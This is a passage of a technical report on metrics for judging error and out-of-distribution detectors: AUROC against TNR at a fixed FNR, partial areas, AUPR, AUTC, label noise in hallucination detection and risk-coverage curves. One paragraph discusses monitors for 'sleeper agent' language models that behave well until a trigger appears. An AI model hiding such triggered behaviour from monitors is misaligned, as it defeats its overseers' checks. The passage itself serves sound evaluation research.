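The TNR at 5% FNR is one point on a curve, and the AUROC is the average height of that curve. No hospital would run a detector that turned away half of its ordinary chest X-rays, but thresholds that reject more than half of the good inputs get half of the weight in the average. That is ten times the weight of thresholds with an FNR of 5% or less.

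This is how Narrow, Equal and Wide, the three detectors of the normal model, come to have the same AUROC. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score is normal with mean $m$ and variance $1 + s^2$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}\right)$$

The fraction is 1.645 for all three detectors, so each has an AUROC of 95%, although their TNRs at 5% FNR range from 65% to 85%. Narrow makes up for its low TNR at 5% FNR with higher TNRs than Wide at thresholds that hardly anyone would use. When the detectors reject half of the good inputs, Narrow catches 99.99% of the bad ones and Wide catches 96.7%. Their ROC curves cross at an FNR of 11%, where both catch 89%.

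### How far apart the two figures can be

Let $T$ be the TNR at 5% FNR. Raising the threshold never lowers the TNR, so at every FNR above 5% the TNR lies between $T$ and 1, and at every FNR below 5% it lies between 0 and $T$. Averaging over the two ranges gives

$$0.95\,T \;\leq\; \text{AUROC} \;\leq\; 0.95 + 0.05\,T$$

Solving for $T$ shows what a published AUROC implies about the TNR at 5% FNR:

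| AUROC | Lowest possible TNR at 5% FNR | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 84% |
| 90% | 0% | 95% |
| 95% | 0% | 100% |
| 97% | 40% | 100% |
| 99% | 80% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 100% |

A detector with an AUROC of about 95% can have any TNR at 5% FNR. Suppose that, for the classifier with 9,500 correct answers and 500 errors, 476 correct answers score below every error and the other 9,024 score above every error. The AUROC is 9,024/9,500 = 94.99%. The threshold for 5% FNR is the 476th-lowest score among the correct answers, which is below all the errors, so the detector catches none of them. If one of those 476 answers instead scores above every error, the AUROC rises to 95.00%, the threshold moves above the errors, and the TNR goes from 0% to 100%.

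Real scores seldom have such a sharp drop-off, and the normal model's range of 65% to 85% is probably closer to what readers will see. Still, the bounds show that a detector can have an AUROC above 90% and be useless at 5% FNR, which is a good reason to distrust verbal grades. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested a scale on which such an AUROC is "excellent", though they called the scale debatable and imprecise.

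The guarantee weakens as the fixed FNR decreases. At an FNR of $a$, the TNR is at least $1 - (1 - \text{AUROC})/a$, so an AUROC of 99% guarantees a TNR of at least 80% at an FNR of 5% but provides no guarantee at 1%.

### Crossing curves and partial areas

When one ROC curve lies above another everywhere, the detector with the higher curve has the higher TNR at every FNR and also the higher AUROC. The two metrics can disagree when the curves cross. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated such a case with two score models. In the first, the positives' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the negatives' scores cluster near 0. In the second, the negatives' scores are spread evenly and the positives' scores cluster near 1. Both have an AUROC of 80%, but from their distributions, the TNR at 5% FNR works out at 19% for the first and 47% for the second. If an operator instead allows 5% of bad inputs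 to be kept, the ranking reverses, with the first keeping 47% of the good inputs and the second 19%.

A partial AUC is a compromise between one threshold and all of them. It covers only part of the ROC curve, for example false negative rates from 0 to $a$:

$$\text{pAUC} = \int_0^a \text{TNR}(u)\, du$$

Dividing by $a$ gives the average TNR in that range. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, a widely used software package, also offer a rescaling by the statistician McClish that puts a random score at 50% and a perfect one at 100%. A random score has a partial area of $a^2/2$ and a perfect one has $a$, so the rescaled value is

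$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{pAUC} - a^2/2}{a - a^2/2}\right)$$

With $a$ = 5%, the partial area separates the three detectors that AUROC cannot tell apart:

| Detector | AUROC | TNR at 5% FNR | Average TNR for FNR from 0 to 5% | Rescaled partial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Equal | 95% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Wide | 95% | 85% | 79% | 89% |

The choice of region on the ROC curve can change how two predictors compare. Robin and colleagues compared a clinical grading scale with a blood protein as predictors of a poor outcome in 141 patients after a brain haemorrhage. In the region where a test wrongly flags at most 10% of the patients who will do well, the partial areas were nearly equal, at 3.1 for the scale and 3.0 for the protein out of a possible 10. In the region where a test finds at least 90% of the patients who will do badly, they were 4.3 for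 the scale and 1.4 for the protein.

Software can easily compute the area under the wrong part of the ROC curve. The AUROC function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, has an option that limits the FPR. With ID inputs as positives, this limits the share of OOD inputs kept. An operator who wants to lose few ID inputs needs a limit on the FNR instead. Swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the scores makes the option limit the share of ID inputs rejected.

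Partial areas also have critics. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that a demand such as "at least 90% sensitivity" has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold it leads to depends on the model and on how common the disease is. This also applies to the TNR at a fixed FNR, and the earlier comparison of Narrow and Wide supports it, since the FNR worth accepting was different for each. A limit on the FNR is a rough substitute for knowing how much harm each kind of error does, but when nobody knows that, it is still closer to actual use than an average over all thresholds. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, suggest that researchers change the limit only by factors of ten unless they have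 a very good reason, so that results remain comparable.

Detectors of misbehaviour in AI models may have to check huge numbers of harmless outputs, so low false-alarm rates matter particularly for them. *PSA*, a forum post addressed to alignment researchers, recommends reporting the share of misbehaviour caught when the detector flags 0.1%, 1% and 5% of harmless cases. In this report's terms, these shares are TNRs at those false negative rates. The post's example is a set of detectors from the AI company Anthropic for "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. The detectors' AUROCs were all between 97% and 99%, too close to show which was best. In the normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 99% would catch 16% of misbehaviour at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% if its scores were spread like Narrow's, and 85% if they were spread like Wide's. *PSA* takes its advice from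 research on privacy attacks, where an attack that reliably exposes one person in a thousand and guesses about the rest is a serious threat even though its AUROC is barely above 50%. Mittag and colleagues likewise report AUROC separately from false alarms at their detectors' actual thresholds.

### Rare errors and the precision-recall curve

AUROC doesn't depend on how common the negatives are. If every wrong answer in a test set appeared ten times, the area would have ten times as many columns, each a tenth as wide, so its size would not change. But the share of rejected answers that are actually wrong does depend on how common errors are. For the detector that rejects 475 of 9,500 correct answers and 250 of 500 errors, that share is 34%. If there were only 50 errors and the rates stayed the same, it would reject 475 correct answers and 25 errors, and the share would fall to 5%.

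This percentage is the precision of the rejections. Precision is the share of selected inputs that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of the target class that is selected. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages the precision over all levels of recall. For a random score, it equals the target class's share of the data, so AUPR depends heavily on which class is the target. For misclassification detection on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 93%. Their AUPR was 100% after rounding with correct answers as the target class and 43% with errors as the target class, compared with chance levels of 95% and 5%.

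Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that the precision-recall curve is better when the class of interest is rare. In one of their simulations, a threshold finds 500 of 1,000 targets and wrongly selects 16% of the other cases. With 1,000 other cases, there are 160 false alarms and precision is about 75%. With 10,000, there are 1,600 false alarms and precision falls to about 25%, but the ROC curve is the same. They also tested five tools that search a worm's genome for a type of small gene, with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The tool with the highest AUROC was not the one with the highest area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 88.6%, but an AUPR of 5.4%, while MiRFinder had the highest AUPR, 10.6%, but an AUROC of only 77.2%.

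McDermott and colleagues deny that rarity is the reason to prefer AUPR. They show that the two measures differ in which ranking mistakes count most. Suppose a detector ranks ten answers from most to least suspicious, and the two errors among them are in places 2 and 5. The precision is 1/2 at the first error and 2/5 at the second, so the AUPR, computed as the average of the two, is 45%. The AUROC is 12/16 = 75%. Moving the error in place 2 up to place 1 raises the AUPR to 70%, while moving the error in place 5 up to place 4 raises it only to 50%. The AUROC rises to 81% in both cases. So whether or not the targets are rare, AUPR suits someone who will act only on the top of the list, such as a chemist choosing a few molecules for expensive tests, but it suits a cancer screening programme badly, because the cases that the programme must not miss may be far down the list.

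Optimising AUPR can also favour some groups in the data over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% targets and the other with 1%. They repeatedly generated a few random changes to the ranking and kept the one that most improved the overall AUPR. This favoured the group with more targets, and the AUROC within the other group fell. Measuring error detection by AUPR could similarly favour detectors that work well on the classes where the classifier errs most. McDermott and colleagues nevertheless found the claim that AUPR is better for rare classes in 424 papers, 167 of which cited nothing in support.

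Richardson and colleagues reply to Saito and Rehmsmeier. They simulated three classifiers on data with 1%, 10% and 50% targets. Each classifier's AUROC was about the same on all three mixtures, while its AUPR changed drastically. Subtracting the chance level from the AUPR, or dividing the AUPR by it, didn't remove the effect, because its size depends on the classifier. They argue that the ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone who knows the TPR, the FPR and the share of targets can calculate the precision.

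Their defence assumes that additional ordinary inputs resemble the existing ones. Suppose we add 90 correct answers to the list of ten, all less suspicious than the first ten. The errors are still in places 2 and 5, and the AUPR is still 45%, but the AUROC rises from 75% to 98%. The TNR at 5% FNR rises from 0% to 100%, because the detector can now reject up to four correct answers instead of none. Richardson and colleagues saw the same pattern in AUROC and AUPR with a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target, and they consider the higher AUROC justified because the task has become easier. The task as a whole is easier, but a person who checks the most suspicious answers one by one finds the errors no sooner, so AUPR describes that person's situation better.

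Researchers still disagree about which metric to use for rare targets. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, selects its models by average precision and also reports AUROC. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for rare targets because even a small FPR can produce many false detections. Van Calster and colleagues reject AUPR because it has no clear interpretation and ignores true negatives. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which reports on a competition to detect early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, notes that neither AUROC nor AUPR shows how many false alarms a clinic would face.

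For detectors, that number is easy to obtain without AUPR. If $\pi$ is the share of good inputs expected in use,

$$\text{precision of rejections} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\text{TNR}}{(1-\pi)\,\text{TNR} + \pi\,\text{FNR}}$$

Readers can insert their own $\pi$, whereas an AUPR is specific to the mixture in the test. For example, with CIFAR-10 images as the positive class, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUPR of 89% against scene photographs and 98% against random noise. The AUROCs were much closer, at 95% and 97%. Part of the AUPR gap comes from the different mixtures, which put the chance levels at 33% and 49%.

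### The costs behind the average

In 2009 the statistician David Hand raised a different objection, that AUROC makes different assumptions about costs for different detectors. Suppose an undetected error does $R$ times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection. Raising the threshold slightly is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than it causes, so at the best threshold $t$ the two are equal:

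$$R\,(1-\pi)\,q(t) = \pi\,p(t)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the scores among positives and negatives. The equation also gives the $R$ for which a given threshold is the best choice. With 95% correct answers, the threshold at 5% FNR is best for Narrow if $R$ is about 2.6, and for Wide if $R$ is about 16. This FNR has the same weight in both AUROCs. If operators always choose the best threshold for their costs, comparing the two AUROCs therefore means judging Narrow and Wide by different distributions of $R$. Hand considered this incoherent, because the harm done by an error depends on the application and not on the detector. He proposed replacing AUROC with the H-measure, which averages the loss over one fixed distribution of costs for all detectors.

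Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri answered in 2011 that the problem comes from assuming an optimal choice of threshold. Suppose that the threshold is instead the score of an input drawn at random from the test set, whatever the costs. With probability $\pi$ it is a positive's score, and then the FNR averages ½ and the FPR averages 1 − AUROC. With probability $1-\pi$ it is a negative's score, and the two averages change places. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the expected share of wrong decisions is

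$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi(1-\pi)\,(2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

On the same test set, a higher AUROC then always means fewer expected mistakes, with no costs that vary from one detector to another.

This answer defends AUROC as a consistent measure, but nobody sets thresholds by drawing inputs at random. Hand's point also applies to the TNR at 5% FNR, since the values of 2.6 and 16 for $R$ are for that threshold. Van Calster and colleagues prefer to keep costs out of AUROC. They recommend using it to measure how well a model separates two groups, and using net benefit to measure the model's usefulness. Net benefit is correct detections minus false alarms weighted by their harm.

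### How far apart the scores lie

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticize all measures that depend only on how scores are ranked. They simulated three groups of three detectors, with nearly the same AUROC within each group. In one group, all three had a perfect AUROC, but some had a wide gap between the ID and OOD scores and others almost none. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues would prefer a wide gap in practice, because with a narrow one a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors. Another simulated detector had an AUROC above 95% although its scores were poorly separated. Of the usual measures, only the share of OOD inputs missed at 5% FNR (1 minus the TNR) revealed the poor separation.

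Their remedy is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the area under the curve of FPR against the threshold and the area under the curve of FNR against the threshold. It requires scores between 0 and 1. The AUTC is 0 for a detector that gives every ID input one extreme score and every OOD input the other, and 0.5 for a random detector.

The AUTC turns out to be simpler than its definition suggests. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the share of inputs above each threshold equals the average score. With $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ as the average confidence of the positives and the negatives, the area under the FPR curve is $\bar{s}_-$ and the area under the FNR curve is $1 - \bar{s}_+$, so

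$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)}{2}$$

AUTC depends only on the difference between the average scores of ID and OOD inputs. Suppose one detector gives every ID input a score of 0.6 and every OOD input 0.4. Another gives a score of 1 to 60% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs, and 0 to the rest. Both have an AUTC of 0.4, but the first detector makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, while the second has an AUROC of 60%, not much better than guessing.

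The AUTC also changes when the scores are rescaled, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. An increasing function that turns 0.4 into 0.1 and 0.6 into 0.9 improves the flawless detector's AUTC from 0.4 to 0.1 but leaves the AUROC and the TNR at 5% FNR unchanged. A score with no lower limit, such as minus the squared Mahalanobis distance, must first be mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and the AUTC depends on the function chosen.

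In medical statistics, the difference between the averages is called the discrimination slope. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because exaggerated probabilities can score better than the true ones. Suppose that half of the inputs are good with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3. A detector that reports these probabilities has an AUTC of 0.42. If it rounds them to 1 and 0, its AUTC improves to 0.30, although rounding adds no information about any input.

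The worry behind the AUTC is reasonable, since a detector whose performance collapses when its scores drift slightly is hard to use. But the width of the gap alone can't show how robust a detector is, because a rescaling that widens the gap can also magnify the drift. Robustness depends on the size of the drift relative to the gap, and measuring that requires scores from new data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether better-separated scores make detection more robust.

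## Misclassification detection: why the figures of two classifiers are hard to compare

Narrow and Wide, the simulated detectors of the last section, had the same two groups of inputs to separate. Misclassification detectors do only if they share a classifier, since different classifiers make different errors. When the classifiers differ, a gap between the detectors' TNRs at 5% FNR, or between their AUROCs, can come from the confidence scores, the classifiers' errors, or both, and the figures alone don't show which.

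Ashukha and colleagues conclude that one should not directly compare AUROCs for misclassification detection between models. They accept such comparisons for many OOD tests, with adversarial images as a possible exception. An attacker usually makes these images for one network, so two networks would be tested on different inputs. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describes the FPR at 95% TPR as a common measure for misclassification detection and repeats the warning for all such measures.

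### A worse classifier with a better score

In the earlier example with 25 answers, the detector had a threshold of 0.61. It rejected three of the five wrong answers and one of the 20 correct ones, with a score of 0.52. Suppose a second classifier gives the same answers with the same scores, except that its answer at 0.52 is wrong. It then has 19 correct answers. Since 5% of 19 is less than one, the detector may not reject any of them, so the threshold is the lowest score of a correct answer, which is again 0.61.

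| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong answers | 20 and 5 | 19 and 6 |
| Rejected | 1 correct, 3 wrong | 4 wrong |
| Kept | 19 correct, 2 wrong | 19 correct, 2 wrong |
| TNR at 5% FNR | 60% | 67% |

Both classifiers reject the same four inputs and return the same 21 answers. The second has the higher TNR only because it gets one of the rejected inputs wrong that the first gets right. It isn't better at any other threshold either. If an operator lowers the threshold enough to keep the input scored 0.52, the first classifier answers it correctly and the second doesn't.

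Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, did the same thing with a real network. They trained a DenseNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and took its 10,000 test predictions. Then they turned the 20, 100 or 300 least confident correct predictions into errors, without changing any confidence score.

| Errors added | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR with errors as the target class |
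|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 93.7% | 43.4% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 94.2% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 95.8% | 72.8% |
| 300 | 92.3% | 98.1% | 91.6% |

By construction, the altered networks are never more accurate than the original at any threshold, but both areas improve with every step. The AUROC, which is the share of correctly ordered pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction, improves for two reasons. A prediction that changes from correct to wrong scores below all the remaining correct ones, so every pair it now forms with them is in the right order. The change also removes the pairs in which it was a correct prediction ranked below an error.

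The TNR at 5% FNR has to rise as well. With 300 added errors, the threshold moves up and all 300 lie below it, so the detector catches at least 300 of the 770 errors, or 39%, even if it caught none before. The stricter bound from the last section guarantees a TNR of about 62% at an AUROC of 98.1%. Only the AURC, which also takes the classifier's accuracy into account, got worse as Ding and colleagues added errors. They warn that using AUROC and AUPR implicitly encourages researchers to sacrifice accuracy when designing confidence scores.

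Jaeger and colleagues describe how a confidence method can unintentionally improve its detection score by making the classifier worse. Many confidence methods change how the classifier learns, for example by adding a term to its training objective. If the change lowers accuracy and the new errors are easy to detect, the detection score rises. In their illustration, three methods give identical confidence scores to the same pictures of apes and bears, and the one that made its classifier less accurate gets the best AUROC. They add that AUPR with errors as the target class is typically highest at the start of training, when the network still makes many errors.

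The effect can be large. Take the classifier with 9,500 correct answers and 500 errors, whose detector has a TNR of 50% at 5% FNR. Suppose a new training method turns another 500 answers into errors, all with scores low enough to be rejected. If the detector still rejects 5% of the correct answers and half of the old errors, it now catches 750 of 1,000 errors, a TNR of 75%. The system keeps 8,550 correct answers and 250 wrong ones. A table that gave only the TNR would show an improvement of 25 points, even though the system keeps 475 fewer answers than before and 2.8% of those it keeps are wrong, up from 2.7%.

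### Does AUROC reward low accuracy?

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) argue in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* that AUROC doesn't favour bad classifiers, or at least not without good reason. They tested 523 pretrained classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly with the maximum softmax probability as the score. The rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). If bad classifiers generally got high AUROCs, the correlation would be clearly negative. The classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

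They also object to the experiment with the altered DenseNet, because a real network that changes its answer would almost certainly change its confidence too. Keeping the confidence exactly the same would require a very particular change in the logits. This is a fair point about how often such clean cases occur, but it doesn't affect Jaeger and colleagues' version, which only requires the new errors to have low scores.

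Galil and colleagues also object that if the alteration continues until every error scores below every remaining correct answer, the AUROC is 100% and the user knows exactly which answers to trust, which they consider a real improvement. But with the same threshold, the original network keeps the same inputs and gives the same correct answers to all of them. The alteration only turns the correct answers below the threshold into errors, without adding any information about which answers are reliable.

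Their case for AUROC is stronger when the scores differ. They imagine two models that predict whether stocks will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95, so its AUROC is 50%. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, so its AUROC is 100%. Out of 1,000 predictions, an investor who follows A gets 950 right and 50 wrong, while one who follows B only when it reports 0.6 gets 400 right and none wrong. B has the higher AUROC because its confidence separates its right predictions from its wrong ones, but if each right prediction earns one unit, B is the better choice only when a wrong one loses more than 11.

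Two real classifiers from the study show the same trade-off. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but has the lowest AUROC of all the classifiers. It never classifies more than 95% of the remaining images correctly, however many it rejects. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% whenever it rejects more than half of the images. For someone who needs that level of accuracy, ViT-B/32-SAM is therefore the better choice, as its higher AUROC indicates, despite its lower overall accuracy.

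The correlation of 0.03 is less reassuring than it looks, because it combines families of networks with strong correlations in opposite directions:

| Family of networks | Number tested | Rank correlation of AUROC with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT (trained without distillation) | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |
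| ResNeXt | 7 | −0.96 |

Choosing among the 28 XCiT networks by AUROC would tend to select a less accurate one. The larger XCiT networks may have less informative scores, or they may no longer make the errors that are easy to detect, which leaves the harder ones. Neither the correlations nor AUROC can distinguish between these explanations.

So Galil and colleagues have a good answer to the claim that AUROC systematically favours bad classifiers, but a weaker one to Ashukha and colleagues' objection that any two classifiers are evaluated on different tests. The differences between tests could cancel out over 523 networks and still determine which of two networks scores higher. Most of the 523 were also built for accuracy, whereas Ding and colleagues were worried about methods designed for detection, whose developers have a reason to accept lower accuracy.

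### Comparing scores on one classifier

The problem disappears when two scores are computed for the same classifier and its answers stay the same. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the logits by the same number, which never changes which class has the largest one. With three or more classes, it can still change the ranking of inputs, as the earlier calculation showed, although Corbière writes that it doesn't and so can't improve misclassification detection. Galil and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC of most of their networks. Since the errors were the same before and after, the gain must come from the scores.

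Monte Carlo dropout is a less clear case. It runs the network many times on each input, with different randomly chosen units switched off, and averages the outputs. The averaged output can favour a different class, so Jaeger and colleagues warn that even comparing it with the ordinary maximum softmax probability can be considerably biased. Galil and colleagues made this comparison on eleven networks. Dropout lowered the AUROC by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points and changed the accuracy by no more than about 0.2 points, so a large number of extra errors can't explain the drop in AUROC. The two versions could still misclassify different images, so the comparison is good evidence against dropout here but not as clean as the one for temperature scaling.

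### The same TNR on easy and hard datasets

Even if two classifiers had the same TNR at the same FNR, their users could have very different experiences. Suppose a classifier with accuracy $a$ labels $N$ inputs. It gets $aN$ right, of which the detector keeps $a(1-\text{FNR})N$ and rejects $a\,\text{FNR}\,N$. It gets $(1-a)N$ wrong, of which the detector keeps $(1-a)(1-\text{TNR})N$ and rejects $(1-a)\,\text{TNR}\,N$. Dividing the wrong answers it keeps by all the answers it keeps gives

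$$\text{error among kept inputs} = \frac{(1-a)(1-\text{TNR})}{(1-a)(1-\text{TNR}) + a\,(1-\text{FNR})}$$

The same division for the rejected inputs gives the last section's formula for the precision of rejections, with $a$ as the share of good inputs. With an FNR of 5% and a TNR of 50%, the results are:

| Accuracy | Inputs rejected | Errors among kept inputs | Real errors among rejected inputs |
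|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 95% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 34% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 80% | 14.0% | 11.6% | 71% |
| 70% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 81% |

The row for 95% accuracy is the earlier example with 500 errors. At 70% accuracy, the detector rejects more than four errors for each correct answer it rejects, yet nearly one in five of the answers it accepts is wrong. Someone who has to check the rejected inputs would therefore find the detector far more useful at 70% accuracy, while someone who has to rely on the accepted answers would much prefer 95%.

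Odds make the pattern easier to see. Dividing the wrong answers in each group by the correct ones gives

$$\text{odds of error among kept inputs} = \frac{1-a}{a} \cdot \frac{1-\text{TNR}}{1-\text{FNR}}$$

$$\text{odds of error among rejected inputs} = \frac{1-a}{a} \cdot \frac{\text{TNR}}{\text{FNR}}$$

In every row of the table, the detector multiplies the odds of an error by 0.53 among the kept inputs and by 10 among the rejected ones. The TNR and FNR determine these factors, and the classifier's accuracy determines the odds that they multiply.

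The formulas also show how much better a detector must be to make up for a weaker classifier. To reduce the errors among kept inputs to 2.7% at 5% FNR, a classifier with 95% accuracy needs a TNR of 50%, one with 90% accuracy needs 76%, and one with 70% accuracy needs 94%. Even then, the weaker classifiers keep fewer inputs because they classify fewer correctly.

Detection itself can also be harder on one dataset than another. Galil and colleagues found AUROCs between 77% and 88% on ImageNet and between 92% and 94% on CIFAR-10. An average over several datasets therefore combines figures that differ in what a detector could achieve and in what the result would mean for a user. Reporting the accuracy beside each TNR, as Hendrycks and Gimpel asked, lets readers work out both shares.

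### When the correctness labels are wrong

It is simple to check a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, because the predicted class either matches the label or doesn't. A language model answers in sentences, and a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. Researchers who test detectors of false answers, often called hallucination detectors, therefore need a procedure to decide which answers were correct. Mistakes in this procedure also change which answers count as positives and negatives.

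A common procedure is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order, calculates what share of each text this series makes up, and combines the two shares into an F1 score (their harmonic mean). An answer counts as correct if its score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris". The answer "The capital of France is Paris" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches. Its score is 2/7, or 0.29, so it counts as wrong.

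Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analysed what such mistakes do to the AUROC. Suppose first that they have nothing to do with the detector's score. Let $p$ be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $q$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (p + q - 1)\left(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

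The mistakes move every detector's AUROC towards 50% by the same factor. If $p + q$ is more than 1, detectors for the same set of answers stay in the right order, apart from chance variation.

Labeling errors can change the order of the figures for two language models, because $p$ and $q$ depend on how often each model is right. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. For a model that is right on 9,500 of 10,000 questions, the judge marks 475 correct answers and 475 wrong answers as wrong, so half of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. A detector with a true AUROC of 90% then appears to have 70%. For a model that is right on 7,000 questions, only 11% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct, and the same AUROC appears as 85%. The TNR at 5% FNR also drops. With the more accurate model, a true TNR of 50% would appear as about 27%, because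 the detector rightly keeps most of the correct answers that the judge marked as wrong.

Labelling mistakes that correlate with the detector's score distort the comparison more, because they favour some detectors over others. One simple detector scores an answer by its probability, the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. Each factor is below 1, so long answers tend to get low scores. ROUGE-L also penalizes long answers. When a long but correct answer fails the ROUGE-L test and the detector rejects it, the evaluation counts the rejection as a success.

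Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods with four language models on four sets of questions, and judged the answers in seven ways. The ranking of the methods depended on how the answers were judged. Answer length alone, used as a detector, competed well under measures of word overlap but came last when another language model judged the answers. Four people each rated 450 answers, and their ratings agreed best with the language-model judges. Santilli and colleagues recommend such judges, provided that researchers first check them against human ratings on the task being studied. They also caution against using the same language model as both judge and detector, since the two could make the same mistakes.

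*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar test with six detectors, two language models and three sets of questions. The researchers first labelled the answers with ROUGE-L and then with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The labels made a great difference for Mistral, one of the two models, on a set of real search queries:

| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with a language-model judge |
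|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 92.5% | 67.8% |
| Eigenscore | 87.3% | 66.9% |
| Perplexity | 85.2% | 58.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 83.6% | 72.9% |
| Length-normalized entropy | 71.8% | 64.5% |
| LogDet | 62.8% | 50.8% |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, went from fourth place to first. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answer's words were on average, lost 26.8 percentage points. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, which is relative to the lower figure. Relative to the original 85.2%, the drop is 31%. The table shows one of the worst cases, however. With Llama, the other model, the average AUROC of perplexity rose slightly, from 71.5% to 72.5%.

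Human raters checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were really wrong, compared with 74% for the language-model judge. The researchers chose the 200 to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers. Still, about a quarter of the answers that the judge marked as wrong were not, so its labels can't be used to establish small differences between detectors. In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. After four repetitions, the AUROC with ROUGE-L labels rose from 85.2% to 96.4% on the search queries, although the answers contained no new information.

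The two studies disagree about whether length is a real sign of error. Santilli and colleagues found it nearly useless once a language model judged the answers. But in *The Illusion of Progress*, which also used such a judge, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 71% for Mistral, better than four of the five more elaborate detectors. The instructions may explain part of the disagreement, since Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. Either way, length is so easy to compute that a new method ought to beat it.

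Some test collections supply both a correct and a false answer to each question, so no new answers need to be judged. Every detector then gets the same positives and negatives, whichever language model it monitors, which removes Ashukha and colleagues' objection. But the model did not make these errors itself, and the wording of an answer can reveal whether it is correct. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections, four of which put the answers into the prompt. A baseline that compared only the wording of the answers, without using the language model, had an AUROC of 98% on HaluEval, one of these four, and at least 69% on the other three. Across the four, the baseline's AUROC accounted for 81% of the variation in the other methods' AUROCs.

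The baseline was at chance on both collections with freely written answers. On RAGTruth, which human experts labelled, all the methods had AUROCs between 43% and 57%, and none was significantly better than guessing. On HaluBench, which an automated judge labelled, two methods that train a small classifier on the language model's internal activations reached about 91%. These two methods were trained and tested on the same judge's labels, so they may partly have learned to predict the judge's mistakes. The collections also contain different kinds of question, which may explain some of the difference in results.

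*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) proposes two remedies. The first is to average the verdicts of several language-model judges, which reduces the influence of any one judge's biases. The second is to use tasks that a program can check exactly, such as mathematics problems, code, or texts that must satisfy given constraints. Exact checking makes $p$ and $q$ equal to 1, but two language models will still fail on different problems, so their detectors will still have different errors to detect.

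## Measures that score the classifier and its rejections together

One detector in the last section had a higher TNR at 5% FNR only because its classifier had become worse. Two measures of the whole system show the decline. Its coverage, the share of inputs it answers rather than rejects, fell from 92.75% to 88%, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers, rose slightly.

### From six answers to a curve

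A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage. We draw one by sorting the answers from most to least confident, keeping one more at each step, and dividing the number of errors so far by the number of answers kept. The table shows these steps for six answers, two of them wrong.

| Score of the last answer kept | That answer | Coverage | Errors kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
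| 0.98 | correct | 17% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 0.95 | correct | 33% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 50% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 0.80 | correct | 67% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.65 | correct | 83% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 2 of 6 | 33% |

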